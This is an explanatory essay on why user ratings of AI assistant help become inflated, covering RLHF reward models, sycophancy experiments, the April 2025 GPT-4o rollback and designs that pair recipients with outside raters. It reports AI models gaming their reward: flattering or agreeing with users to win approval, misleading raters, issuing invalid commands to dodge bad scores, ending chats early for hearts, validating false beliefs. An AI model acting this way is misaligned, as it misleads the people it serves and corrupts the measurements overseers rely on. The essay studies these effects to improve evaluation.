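# Separating Raters from Recipients in Evaluating AI Assistance

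## How ratings of AI help are made and how they become inflated

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are programs built on language models, which produce text in reply to text. People use them for advice, writing, programming and company. The firms that build assistants need to judge whether the help is good, and much of their evidence is opinion. The *recipient*, the person who asks for and receives the help, may press a thumbs-up button, leave a heart on a message or pick the better of two answers. Firms also pay *outside raters*, people who judge help they did not receive. An AI model can do the same job.

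Recipients know best what they wanted, but the assistant's answer is often their main source of information about whether that answer is good. An assistant can therefore earn a higher rating either by helping more or by changing what the recipient thinks of the help, and the rating alone is not enough to tell which happened.

### From a request to a score

Suppose a tenant's boiler has broken, and she asks an assistant whether she may pay for the repair and deduct the cost from her rent. The assistant says she may, gives two confident reasons, and adds that it is sorry about the cold. She has no legal training, so she judges the answer mostly by the reasons it gives. She expects her landlord to complain but give in, and she presses thumbs-up. Whether the advice was good depends on the law where she lives and on what the landlord does next month, but the firm that receives her rating learns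 neither.

Her rating is an *immediate rating*, given at the end of the interaction, before anyone knows the consequences. The firm can pool it with thousands of others to compare two versions of the assistant, typically in an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. The firm can also train the model on the ratings.

The usual way to train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this in three steps. First, contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same request, and the researchers used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model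 that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces human raters in this last step because people are too slow and expensive to score every answer. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated September 2026), Lambert calls the reward model's signal at best a proxy for the real objective. He also describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training process, which includes rewards for answers that can be verified.

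*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the quality of an answer from the rating a person gives it, and both from the reward model's prediction of that rating. Training directly optimizes the prediction. When the prediction rises, the person's rating may not, and a higher rating may not mean a better answer.

### Four choices in a rating procedure

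Anyone who sets up a rating procedure has to decide who rates, what the rater sees, when they rate, and what to check the rating against. A thumbs-up button requires the least effort on all four. The recipient rates the help immediately and sees everything, including the product's name, and nobody checks the rating.

There are respectable arguments for having either outside raters or recipients judge AI help. Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors to judge answers to requests that came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and they acknowledged that a contractor who reads only the request may misjudge what the customer meant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for returning to recipients, because expert raters who follow a firm's guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. Recipients' reactions are informative.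 *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) traces most negative feedback in conversations to an unsatisfying answer, although training on such feedback improved results on one benchmark and not on a harder one. But few recipients react. In Meta's data, only about one message in a thousand received a heart.

What a rater sees depends partly on *blinding*, which means withholding facts that could bias the rater, such as which system produced the output. For instance, Wen and colleagues did not tell their evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

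A rater gives an immediate rating before learning what the help led to, and a *delayed rating* afterward. The distinction is not always sharp. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a coding model at the software firm Cursor that usually gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging a complete outcome.

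The remaining choice is whether to compare the rating with *ground truth*, a correct answer or measured result established independently of anyone's approval of the output. Wen and colleagues could do this because they used reading questions with known answers and programming problems with tests that a correct program must pass. In the tenant's case, someone would have to look up the law. Many requests people make of an assistant have no established answer to check against.

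### Routes of influence

The most obvious way to get a better rating is to convince the rater that the answer is right. A wrong answer with a persuasive argument can score as well as a correct one. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or sycophantic. Sycophancy is agreement, flattery or validation at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism.

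*The rater's forecast of what will follow* is a separate matter. The tenant might be right about the law and wrong about the landlord, who responds by declining to renew her lease. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give this route a formal definition. What an immediate rating captures, in their account, is the rater's *foresight value*: the benefit the rater expects, averaged over the states of the world that the rater now thinks possible. The conversation has just shaped those beliefs, so the assistant can raise the expected benefit while the actual benefit stays put. Their illustration is a shopper who wants an 8K television and hears, falsely, that a particular set has one. The shopper's satisfaction lasts until the box is open. (Their remedy is to collect ratings after a simulated outcome.)

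*Liking for the assistant* can raise a rating without changing what the rater believes about the advice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, gives some evidence of this from practice. The characters' developers trained models to predict users' reactions and found that these models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns and too little to the latest answer. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are most common, so the models scored pleasantries too highly.

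*Prior expectations of the product* can affect how users rate an answer. A tenant who has read that the assistant is good at law may judge its answer more charitably. Liang and colleagues note that users typically judge an interaction against their earlier ones, so a newcomer and a long-time user could rate an identical answer differently.

The last route, *interference with the measurement itself*, does not work through users' opinions. Cursor turns users' responses into training rewards and can release a new version of its model as often as every five hours. Its engineers at first discarded any interaction in which the model issued an invalid command. The model began issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. The engineers fixed this by counting such commands as failures. The scoring also gave no penalty for code the model had not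 written, so the model increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the pressure was against clarifying questions, because users rarely give them a thumbs-up and the predictor came to prefer long answers. Neither pressure had much to do with whether a user needed the question.

| Route of influence | Choice that should close it |
|---|---|
| Belief that the answer is right | What to check against: ground truth |
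| Forecast of what will follow | When: a delayed rating |
| Liking for the assistant | Who: an outside rater |
| Prior expectations of the product | What the rater sees: blinding to the source |
| Interference with the measurement | What to check against: an independent result for a random *audit sample* of interactions, including those that produced no score |

The pairing is simpler than real procedures. An outside rater who reads the tenant's conversation isn't living in a cold flat or feeling grateful for the help, so neither affects the rating. But the rater reads the same two confident reasons and may know no more law than she does, so that confidence can still influence the rating.

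### What counts as inflation

The term "inflation" comes from school testing. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* uses "test score inflation" to describe gains on high-stakes exams that outpace gains on low-stakes tests, and finds a considerable amount of it in several American states. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that matching a test closely to the curriculum does not prevent inflation. Careful instructions to raters are the closest equivalent in ratings of AI help, and they may not prevent inflation either.

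For an AI system, *score inflation* is a rise in its score that exceeds the rise in the quality that the score should measure. With S for the score and Q for quality, before (1) and after (2) some change to the system:

inflation = (S₂ − S₁) − (Q₂ − Q₁)

Suppose raters approve 60% of an assistant's answers and 50% of its answers are correct. After an update, raters approve 75% of its answers, and 52% are correct. Approval has risen by 15 percentage points and correctness by 2, which gives 13 points of inflation.

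The 13 points could come from raters accepting more wrong answers. Assume that raters approve 90% of correct answers both before and after the update. Before the update, correct answers account for 45 of the 60 points of approval. The other 15 come from the wrong half of the answers, so raters accepted 30% of the wrong ones. This share is the *false positive rate*. After the update, correct answers account for 46.8 points, and the remaining 28.2 come from the 48% of answers that are wrong. The false positive rate is then about 59%, nearly double what it was, although approval rose by only 15 points.

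The subtraction only makes sense when both measures use a common scale. Approval and correctness do here, since both are percentages of answers, but star ratings and money saved do not. Liang and colleagues rescaled a five-point satisfaction rating to run from −1 to 1, like their measure of the user's real benefit. This lets a reader compare the two lines on a chart, but it does not make a tenth of a point mean the same thing on each. Whether each measure rose or fell is safer evidence. In their simulations of standard RLHF, satisfaction rose while real benefit fell, which counts as inflation on any reasonable scale.

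Inflation also differs from plain generosity because it can change how systems rank. In the example, approval was already 10 points above correctness before the update. If raters added the same 10 points to every system, the 60% approval rating would mislead anyone judging whether the assistant was good enough, but the ranking would not change. A rival that is correct 58% of the time would score 68% and rightly beat the original assistant. The same rival would lose to the updated assistant, which scores 75% despite being correct less often.

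Reward models have the same property. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on the difference between the scores of a preferred and a rejected answer, and they point out that adding a constant to every score therefore changes nothing. A rater who is equally lenient with all answers does no harm to training, but one who is more lenient with confident answers does, because the model can learn to sound more confident.

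### Measuring a model and training on the same rating

A rating can work well as a measurement but badly as a training target. Han and colleagues tested both uses with the hearts that users gave Meta's assistant. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it to score ten versions of the assistant, none of which they had optimised directly for hearts. The predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version received from users. They then made the predictor part of the training reward. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on the predictor received 28% more hearts than the baseline. Its helpfulness score, which is a reward model's prediction of what expert raters would prefer, fell by 16%. The fall is therefore not a direct measurement of worse help, and the researchers attribute some of it to training effort that went to hearts instead.

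In the training data, messages that contained "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. After training, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye to people who had not finished. Training had made high-scoring features more common, which can happen without the model aiming to please or mislead anyone and without the developers intending it. Wen and colleagues coined the term "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended") for misleading behaviour that emerges in this way.

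Real users did give more hearts in that experiment, but in other cases only the predicted rating rises. For version 12 of the models in *CharacterFlywheel*, a reward model scored the new answers higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, yet engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. The team wanted to raise engagement, which is not a measure of good advice. It afterwards kept such win rates below 65%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had studied the same failure in the laboratory, with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts that the gold score rose and then declined as training moved the model further from its starting point. This later paper defines overoptimisation as the stage when a higher proxy score means lower true reward. Inflation starts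 earlier, since ratings in the invented example were already inflated while quality was still rising slowly. Because the gold model is fixed, such an experiment captures errors in predicting ratings but not changes in the raters.

Selection falls between measuring and training. A firm compares versions of a model and releases the one that people rate higher. A few such choices push a model toward higher ratings much less than thousands of training steps do, but a firm that uses the same signal for both no longer has an independent check on its training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards. The A/B tests before release also included thumbs data, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI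 released it because users in the tests had responded well. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, so how much the thumbs data contributed is unknown.

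## What an assistant can change in its recipient's rating

The cheapest way to rate AI help is to ask recipients for an immediate rating and leave it unchecked. Whether other procedures are worth their extra cost depends on how much an assistant can change this rating by its own behaviour. Researchers can find out by randomly assigning people to assistants that behave differently and comparing the ratings. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a consistent difference in ratings must come from the assistants. Finding out whether the better-rated assistant deserved its rating requires a separate measure of how good the help was.

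### Taking the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments of this kind in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. The experiments tested advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in the United States. They had already described two of the experiments in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In each experiment, some participants received answers that approved of what the user had done, and others received answers that disapproved.

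Two of the experiments used imagined conflicts. The researchers took four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. The researchers used GPT-4o's reply as the sycophantic version and had GPT-4o rewrite it in the same style to follow the Reddit users' argument. Each participant imagined being the writer, read one of the two replies and wrote a message to the other person, then rated the reply and their own conduct in the dispute from 1 to 7. The 804 people in one experiment knew the replies came from an AI. The 801 people in the other saw a label attributing the reply to either an AI or a person.

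For the live chat, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues gave the model hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. They checked that the approving version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial assistants do.

Participants in the live chat rated the approving assistant's answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The first imagined-conflict experiment gave the same two figures. In the experiment with source labels, the quality gap was about 15%. (Participants there also gave identical text a higher rating when the label attributed it to a person, which is the sort of effect that blinding is meant to remove.)

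In the live chat, the 9% difference was about half a point on the seven-point scale. The same conversations had a bigger effect on what people thought of themselves. Participants who had talked to the approving assistant rated their own conduct about one point closer to "right", a gap of 25%, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. With imagined conflicts and no source label, these gaps were 62% and 28%. Cheng and colleagues also report that 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, against 50% of those who had read an approving one.

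For the imagined conflicts, there is a reasonable case that participants' higher rating of the sycophantic reply was inflated. Reddit users had reached their verdict before any AI model answered, so the verdict doesn't depend on anyone's approval of the answer. By that standard, the sycophantic reply was the worse one. The standard is only a majority opinion on one forum, although the researchers got similar results on how often models side with users when they used paid crowdworkers' judgements instead.

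The live chat is harder to interpret, because nobody established who had been at fault. The researchers asked for ambiguous situations, and the disapproving assistant was instructed to call the user's actions unacceptable whatever the user described. Some participants must have behaved well, yet the assistant told them for eight rounds that they had not, so a low rating from them would be accurate.

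Neither kind of experiment included a neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left it out because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Each of their percentages is therefore the gap between an approving and a disapproving assistant. Approval might have raised ratings, disapproval might have lowered them, or both, and the same is true of users' certainty that they were right. So the 9% does not measure how far an ordinary assistant could raise its rating by becoming more sycophantic.

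Participants gave little sign of noticing any of this. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that people described the assistant as objective or fair about equally often whether or not it had approved of them. In the experiment with source labels, approval affected participants' certainty more when they thought the adviser more objective. Recipients who recognised flattery could discount it when rating, but these recipients mostly seem to have taken approval for an independent opinion.

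### Comparison with an ordinary assistant

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, include the comparison that the conflict experiments lack. They built four personas from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The *baseline* persona had no special instructions. The *objective* persona was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence. The *soft-sycophantic* persona was told to affirm the user's view before gently raising concerns, and the *hard-sycophantic* persona was told never to say the user was wrong.

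The researchers first tested the personas without human participants. They asked each one factual questions from TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions, and then had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong or alternative answer. After this pressure, the objective persona was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the hard-sycophantic persona 8.7%. The personas did not differ much in what they knew, since all four scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test with no user pushing back.

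People then used the personas in two studies. In the first, 200 participants each discussed three policy questions (content moderation on social media, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics) with a single persona. After each discussion, they rated the assistant on five-point scales. In the second, 198 participants each drafted two emails, got feedback from a persona and revised the drafts themselves. An AI model graded the emails from 0 to 5 without information about which persona had helped.

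| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Respect rating, relative to objective | Satisfaction rating, relative to objective | Average gain in email score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

Participants rated the objective persona well below all the others for respect and satisfaction, and about half a point below the baseline for trust. But they rated the two sycophantic personas no higher than the baseline. Although the hard-sycophantic persona gave way on almost every factual question in the test, its satisfaction rating, taken at face value, was slightly lower than the baseline's.

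I don't think this result shows that extra sycophancy has no effect on ratings. There were only about 50 people per persona, so a difference of a quarter of a point could easily have gone undetected. The baseline's average satisfaction rating was also 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. Naveed and Fain raise the more interesting possibility that the ordinary model was already sycophantic enough to gain most of what sycophancy can add to ratings. On one set of opinion questions, it chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, while a model that ignored that view would average 50%. When a user said they liked a piece of writing, the model's feedback became more positive in about 95% of the comparisons that were not ties, slightly more often than for either sycophantic persona.

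If that is right, comparing a new version of a product with the current one will not reveal the problem, because both scores include the bonus. A developer who made the assistant less sycophantic would see its ratings fall and might conclude the update was a mistake.

The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, so nobody in the study gave a high rating to an assistant that had just abandoned a correct answer under pressure. The policy questions had no correct answers. The email study had a gradable outcome, but the personas did not differ detectably on it. People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but their final emails were no better. The emails were short and fairly easy, which may have left little for good feedback to improve. The email study therefore gives no evidence that the sycophantic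 personas made emails worse, and the case against them rests on the factual test.

Participants changed their stated opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between personas. The objective persona may have lowered participants' confidence more often than the baseline did. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the baseline, but the overall test for this effect narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they had examined.

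### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update seems to be a case where going beyond the ordinary level did please users, at least those in the A/B tests before its release. OpenAI has not said how much more they liked it, which makes the episode hard to compare with the persona study. A test on a product with hundreds of millions of users can detect differences far too small for a study of 200 people to find. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and users may have liked those.

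OpenAI's automated evaluations also generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The expert testers who had felt that something was off were experienced model designers inside the company who spent time talking to each new version. Some worried about the change in tone and style, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh a vague unease among a few of its experts against favourable numbers from recipients, and it later said it had made the wrong choice.

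OpenAI says that during training the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It considers thumbs data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says the data can favour agreeable answers.

The release reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. User feedback therefore helped expose the problem, although it had also helped hide it. OpenAI does not specify the kind of feedback, but a complaint about repeated flattery provides different information from a thumbs-up on one flattering answer.

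In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a fuller account that followed, it committed to adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, giving hands-on testing more weight, and treating personality or reliability problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests looked good. In some cases it would also let volunteers try a model early and comment on it. Most of these commitments make a release less dependent on immediate ratings alone. They are statements of intent, and neither account offers evidence of how well they work.

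### Who asks for the rating

Politeness, as well as an assistant's answers, can make recipients generous. A teacher who asks her own students how the lesson went will probably hear kinder answers than a stranger would. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people treat machines the same way. Thirty people did a task with a text-based computer and then answered questions about its performance. Some answered on the same computer, some on an identical one, and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more positively than the others did. A second study of 30 people, with computers that used voice, had the same result.

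The ratings given to the same computer were also more alike. An average appears more precise when the ratings vary less, so politeness could make a score both too high and more convincing.

These studies were small, with about ten people per condition if the groups were equal, and computers have since become ordinary. They were based on the idea that people apply social rules to computers even when they know better, which is called Computers Are Social Actors (CASA). Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, disputes this theory for the kind of machine those studies used. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a later preprint, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while older adults do, particularly those between 43 and 51. It suggests that the effect has faded in young adults because of familiarity.

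Chatbots might bring the effect back, since they converse far more like people than a 1990s desktop did. Tests of the original design with current chatbots are hard to find, though one would be simple to run. After the same conversation, the chatbot would ask half the participants how it had done, and the researchers would ask the other half the same question on a separate form.

Participants in both the conflict and the persona studies described above gave their ratings in the researchers' questionnaires, and the assistant never asked for them. If people give higher ratings out of politeness when a chatbot asks, those studies did not capture that effect, and ratings collected inside a product could be higher still. A thumbs-up button falls between a questionnaire and a direct request from the assistant, because it sits beside the assistant's answer but the assistant doesn't ask anyone to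 press it.

### Warmth as part of the help

Some of this may not be error, because people want an assistant to be pleasant, and pleasantness may help them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites research in which people trusted machines more when the machines followed social etiquette, and etiquette improved both satisfaction and task performance. If a courteous assistant helps people get more done, its higher rating partly reflects better help.

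Recipients are also the best judges of some qualities. Someone who says that an assistant did not respect their view can hardly be mistaken about how the conversation felt. How much of a higher rating counts as inflation therefore depends on which quality the rating is meant to measure. If a firm wants to know whether users feel respected, the objective persona's low rating for respect is correct. The same rating is misleading if the firm uses it to decide which persona gives more reliable information.

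The objection is especially strong against the persona study, because the prompts changed tone along with agreement. They told the objective persona to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, and the sycophantic ones to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot tell whether participants disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it. An accurate assistant that was more polite might have closed much of the gap.

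Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of a friendly tone separately from that of taking the user's side. In the imagined-conflict experiment without source labels, each reply had a neutral, machine-like version and a friendly version with the same content. Taking the user's side affected the quality rating, the intention to return and participants' certainty that they were right, while the friendly tone had no significant effect of its own on any of these. At least in that experiment, then, participants rated replies higher because of what they said about the user's conduct, not because of their warmth. Tone might matter more to someone upset about a real conflict than to someone imagining one.

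Warmth can even count against an assistant that agrees too readily. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) compared agents that adapted their stance to the user's with agents that kept a consistent one, and complimentary agents with neutral ones. Twenty-six participants who talked to the complimentary agent that adapted its stance expressed scepticism, and the comparison to a "yes man" came up. Sun and Wang suggest that users are more likely to mistake agreement for genuine validation when the tone is neutral. One participant with a complimentary agent that kept its own stance liked that it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints". An assistant can apparently be kind without changing its stance to match the user's, and some users prefer that.

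A firm could try to separate the real benefit from the error by asking separately how pleasant and how capable the assistant was. The trust ratings in the conflict experiments suggest that this would only partly work. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant was dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous, and the approving assistant scored 6 to 8% higher on these items combined. Participants were not necessarily confusing kindness with competence, because someone who believes they were in the right has good reason to think an assistant more capable when it agrees. If that belief is wrong, asking about capability more precisely will not correct the rating.

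## Recipients and outside raters judging the same output

Someone who wrongly believes she was in the right in a dispute will rate an agreeable answer highly, however carefully the firm words its question, but a person with no stake in the dispute might not. The most direct way to use an outsider's judgment is a *paired design*, in which the recipient rates an output and an outside rater then reads the same transcript and rates it on the same scale. Because both judge the same words, any difference between their ratings must come from the raters.

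A recipient's higher rating may be inflated, or it may reflect something the outside rater doesn't know. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler gives the assistant's answer five points out of five and an outside rater gives it three. The answer's confident tone may have swayed her. But she may also have already sent her landlord two written requests, which could make the advice sounder in her case than it looks to someone who has read only her one-line question. The outside rater can also give the higher score, for example by admiring a thorough answer that the tenant had no time to read. And the two groups may use the scale differently, since people who rate answers all day may give fewer fives.

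### Comparing two versions of an output

A second version of the output helps separate these explanations. In this invented example, two versions of an assistant give the same advice, one plainly and one with compliments. The firm randomly assigns each recipient to one version, then shows the transcripts to outside raters.

| Average rating (invented) | Plain version | Flattering version | Change |
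|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 3.8 | 4.3 | +0.5 |
| Outside raters | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 |

The plain version contains no flattery, so its gap of 0.2 must have another cause, such as recipients' knowledge of their own needs or a more generous use of the scale. That cause is probably present in the flattering version too. Subtracting 0.2 from the flattering version's gap of 0.7 leaves 0.5, a *difference in differences* that estimates how much the compliments inflated recipients' ratings.

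The estimate depends on two assumptions, which a little algebra makes visible. Let R be the recipients' average rating of a version and O the outside raters' average:

R = Q + K + I + a

O = Q + J + b

Q is the quality that anyone can see in the transcript, and K is any further benefit that only the recipient knows about. I is the assistant's influence on recipients' opinions beyond real benefit, and J is its influence on outside raters. The constants a and b stand for each group's general generosity. Writing Δ for the change from the plain version to the flattering one:

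ΔR − ΔO = ΔK + ΔI − ΔJ

Visible quality and general generosity cancel out. The remainder equals ΔI, the inflation, only if flattery gives recipients no benefit that outsiders miss (ΔK = 0) and does not sway the outsiders (ΔJ = 0).

If the compliments also charm the outside raters, the estimate will be too low, and a falsehood that persuades both groups equally won't show up in it. The estimate will be too high if the compliments have benefits that the outside raters don't see. For example, compliments might give a nervous job applicant the courage to send a letter. If that is worth 0.2 points, the true inflation is 0.3.

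To test for hidden benefits, a firm could ask recipients to write down what they need and already know before they see the output, then give these notes to a new group of outside raters. If this group rates the plain version 3.6 and the flattering one 3.8, the estimate falls to 0.3, and some of the apparent inflation was a benefit the first group missed. If the ratings don't change, the assumption looks safer, though only for needs that recipients could put into words.

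Another test is to examine what recipients do afterward. If encouragement helps people write, their writing should improve. Naveed and Fain ran this kind of test with the email task in their persona study and found no detectable benefit from sycophancy. People could still feel better without their work improving.

### Flattery seen by its target and by observers

Gordon's (1996) meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that flattery and similar tactics between people work better on the person they are aimed at than on observers. Vonk (2002), in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, attributed this difference mainly to targets' wish to think well of themselves. People who receive a compliment would like it to be true, which gives them a reason to think well of whoever gave it. Observers don't have this reason, so they are freer to suspect an ulterior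 motive.

This supports the basic idea of the paired design, with two reservations. Much of this research concerns how much people like the flatterer rather than how good they think the flatterer's advice is. Outside raters can also be too suspicious. If they mark down sincere and deserved praise, their ratings of the warmer version fall, and the difference in differences overstates the inflation.

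Observers may be less suspicious of an assistant than of a colleague who wants a promotion. In the conflict experiments by Cheng and colleagues, even recipients described an approving assistant as objective about as often as a disapproving one.

### Thumbs ratings and a model's reading of the same conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compares recipients' ratings with an outside rater's assessments of 563,612 interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The interactions took place from October 2024 to November 2025, and in each one the user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The outside rater was an AI model, called an *AI judge* when used this way.

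The judge rated conversations for what the researchers call disempowerment potential, not for how good the help was. This potential has three forms. *Reality distortion* is the risk that a conversation gives the user false beliefs, for instance because the assistant agrees that the neighbours are spying. In *value judgment distortion*, the user lets the assistant make moral judgments for them, and in *action distortion*, the user lets it make personal decisions, such as what to text an ex-partner. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where none of this seemed relevant. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form.

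To validate the grading, one person labelled 50 conversations on these three scales and four related ones, such as the user's vulnerability, which gave 350 labels. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the label exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure somewhat overstates the classifier's accuracy, because the analysis flagged conversations graded moderate or severe, and an error of one level, from mild to moderate, puts a conversation in the wrong group. With only one labeller, the validation also could not measure how often two people would have agreed. A separate check on 5,000 conversations showed that the small model had discarded about 12% of those that the larger one would have flagged for at least one of the three forms.

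Across rated interactions, 79.8% of ratings were thumbs-up. For all three forms of distortion, flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than this average, and Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area. They reason that the ratings should have been lower if users had noticed these qualities and disliked them.

Recipients' thumbs recorded satisfaction, while the judge recorded a risk, so the result is not necessarily evidence of large-scale inflation. A conversation flagged for action distortion, in particular, may still contain good help. In one of the paper's synthetic examples, a parent asks what to do about a toddler who is screaming because the television is off. Two answers both advise keeping it off. A grading model counted one as disempowering because it gives orders, while the other adds that the parent knows the child best. A parent dealing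 with a tantrum could sensibly prefer the orders, and that preference would reflect a real benefit of the kind labelled K above. The case for inflation is stronger with reality distortion, because it is hard to see what someone gains from having a delusion confirmed, apart from comfort.

Timing may also explain a little of the difference. Thumbs-up rates rose from about 73% at the end of 2024 to nearly 84% a year later, and flagged conversations became more common too, so a disproportionate share of them came from months when users were giving higher ratings in general. If flagged conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, the monthly rates imply that timing alone would raise their average thumbs-up rate by a little under one percentage point. The researchers report looking at subject areas separately but not at months.

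The sample is also a problem because it includes only people who chose to press a button. If users are especially keen to reward an assistant that has just confirmed their suspicions, flagged conversations will look more popular among the users who rated them than they were among recipients generally. The data also don't include the same user's rating of a different answer, so there is no equivalent of the plain version in the invented example.

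#### Users who acted on the advice

Other classifiers looked for signs in the transcript that the risk had become real. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted or coached, then returned to say they regretted it or that it did not sound like them. Users gave conversations with such signs a thumbs-up much less often than average, but they gave a thumbs-up more often than average when they had apparently adopted a false belief.

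Both results fit the idea that a rating follows the recipient's opinion of the help. Users who discovered that they had made a mistake rated the assistant lower, while the others stayed grateful. The researchers also describe users in a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations who acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, for example by ending relationships or preparing public announcements. Most expressed continued belief and no regret.

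The result for regretted actions is less informative than it looks because it is partly circular. The classifier counted expressions of regret as evidence that a harmful action had taken place, so it selected users who were already unhappy and missed those who acted on poor advice but never returned to complain. Ratings were also low where users had apparently adopted moral judgments that were not their own, but this is weak evidence because the researchers could not find any confirmed examples when they developed that classifier. The result for false beliefs is not circular in this way, but it also rests on limited validation, with only a handful of confirmed examples.

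Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answers the model scored highest. This changed the share of disempowering answers little. The model did not seem to score such answers higher, although users favoured them, but its scores did not screen them out either.

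### Failures that recipients never signal

Recipients can report only the failures they notice, and many who notice one say nothing. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how many failures go unreported. They had AI models look for failures in 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% contained a clear sign, and 9% were mixed.

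Most often in these cases, the user just left. In some, the assistant gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it. In others, the assistant addressed a different goal from the user's, but plausibly enough that neither of them mentioned it.

These figures measure whether users stayed silent, not whether they were satisfied. Someone who left may have noticed the mistake and been willing to press thumbs-down if the firm had asked. Also, in 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so wrote nothing after seeing the answer. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without a sign falls to 50%, which is still large and is a better measure of whether recipients speak up when they have the chance.

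The evidence that the failures were real depends on the accuracy of the AI judges. Two models agreed on the type of failure, or its absence, in 94% of a test sample. Instead of reading the conversations, both worked from the same short list of signals, such as a user's expression of frustration, that three models had extracted beforehand. When the two models judged the transcripts directly, they agreed 86% of the time. Any mistakes in the shared list would affect both judges, so the 94% agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

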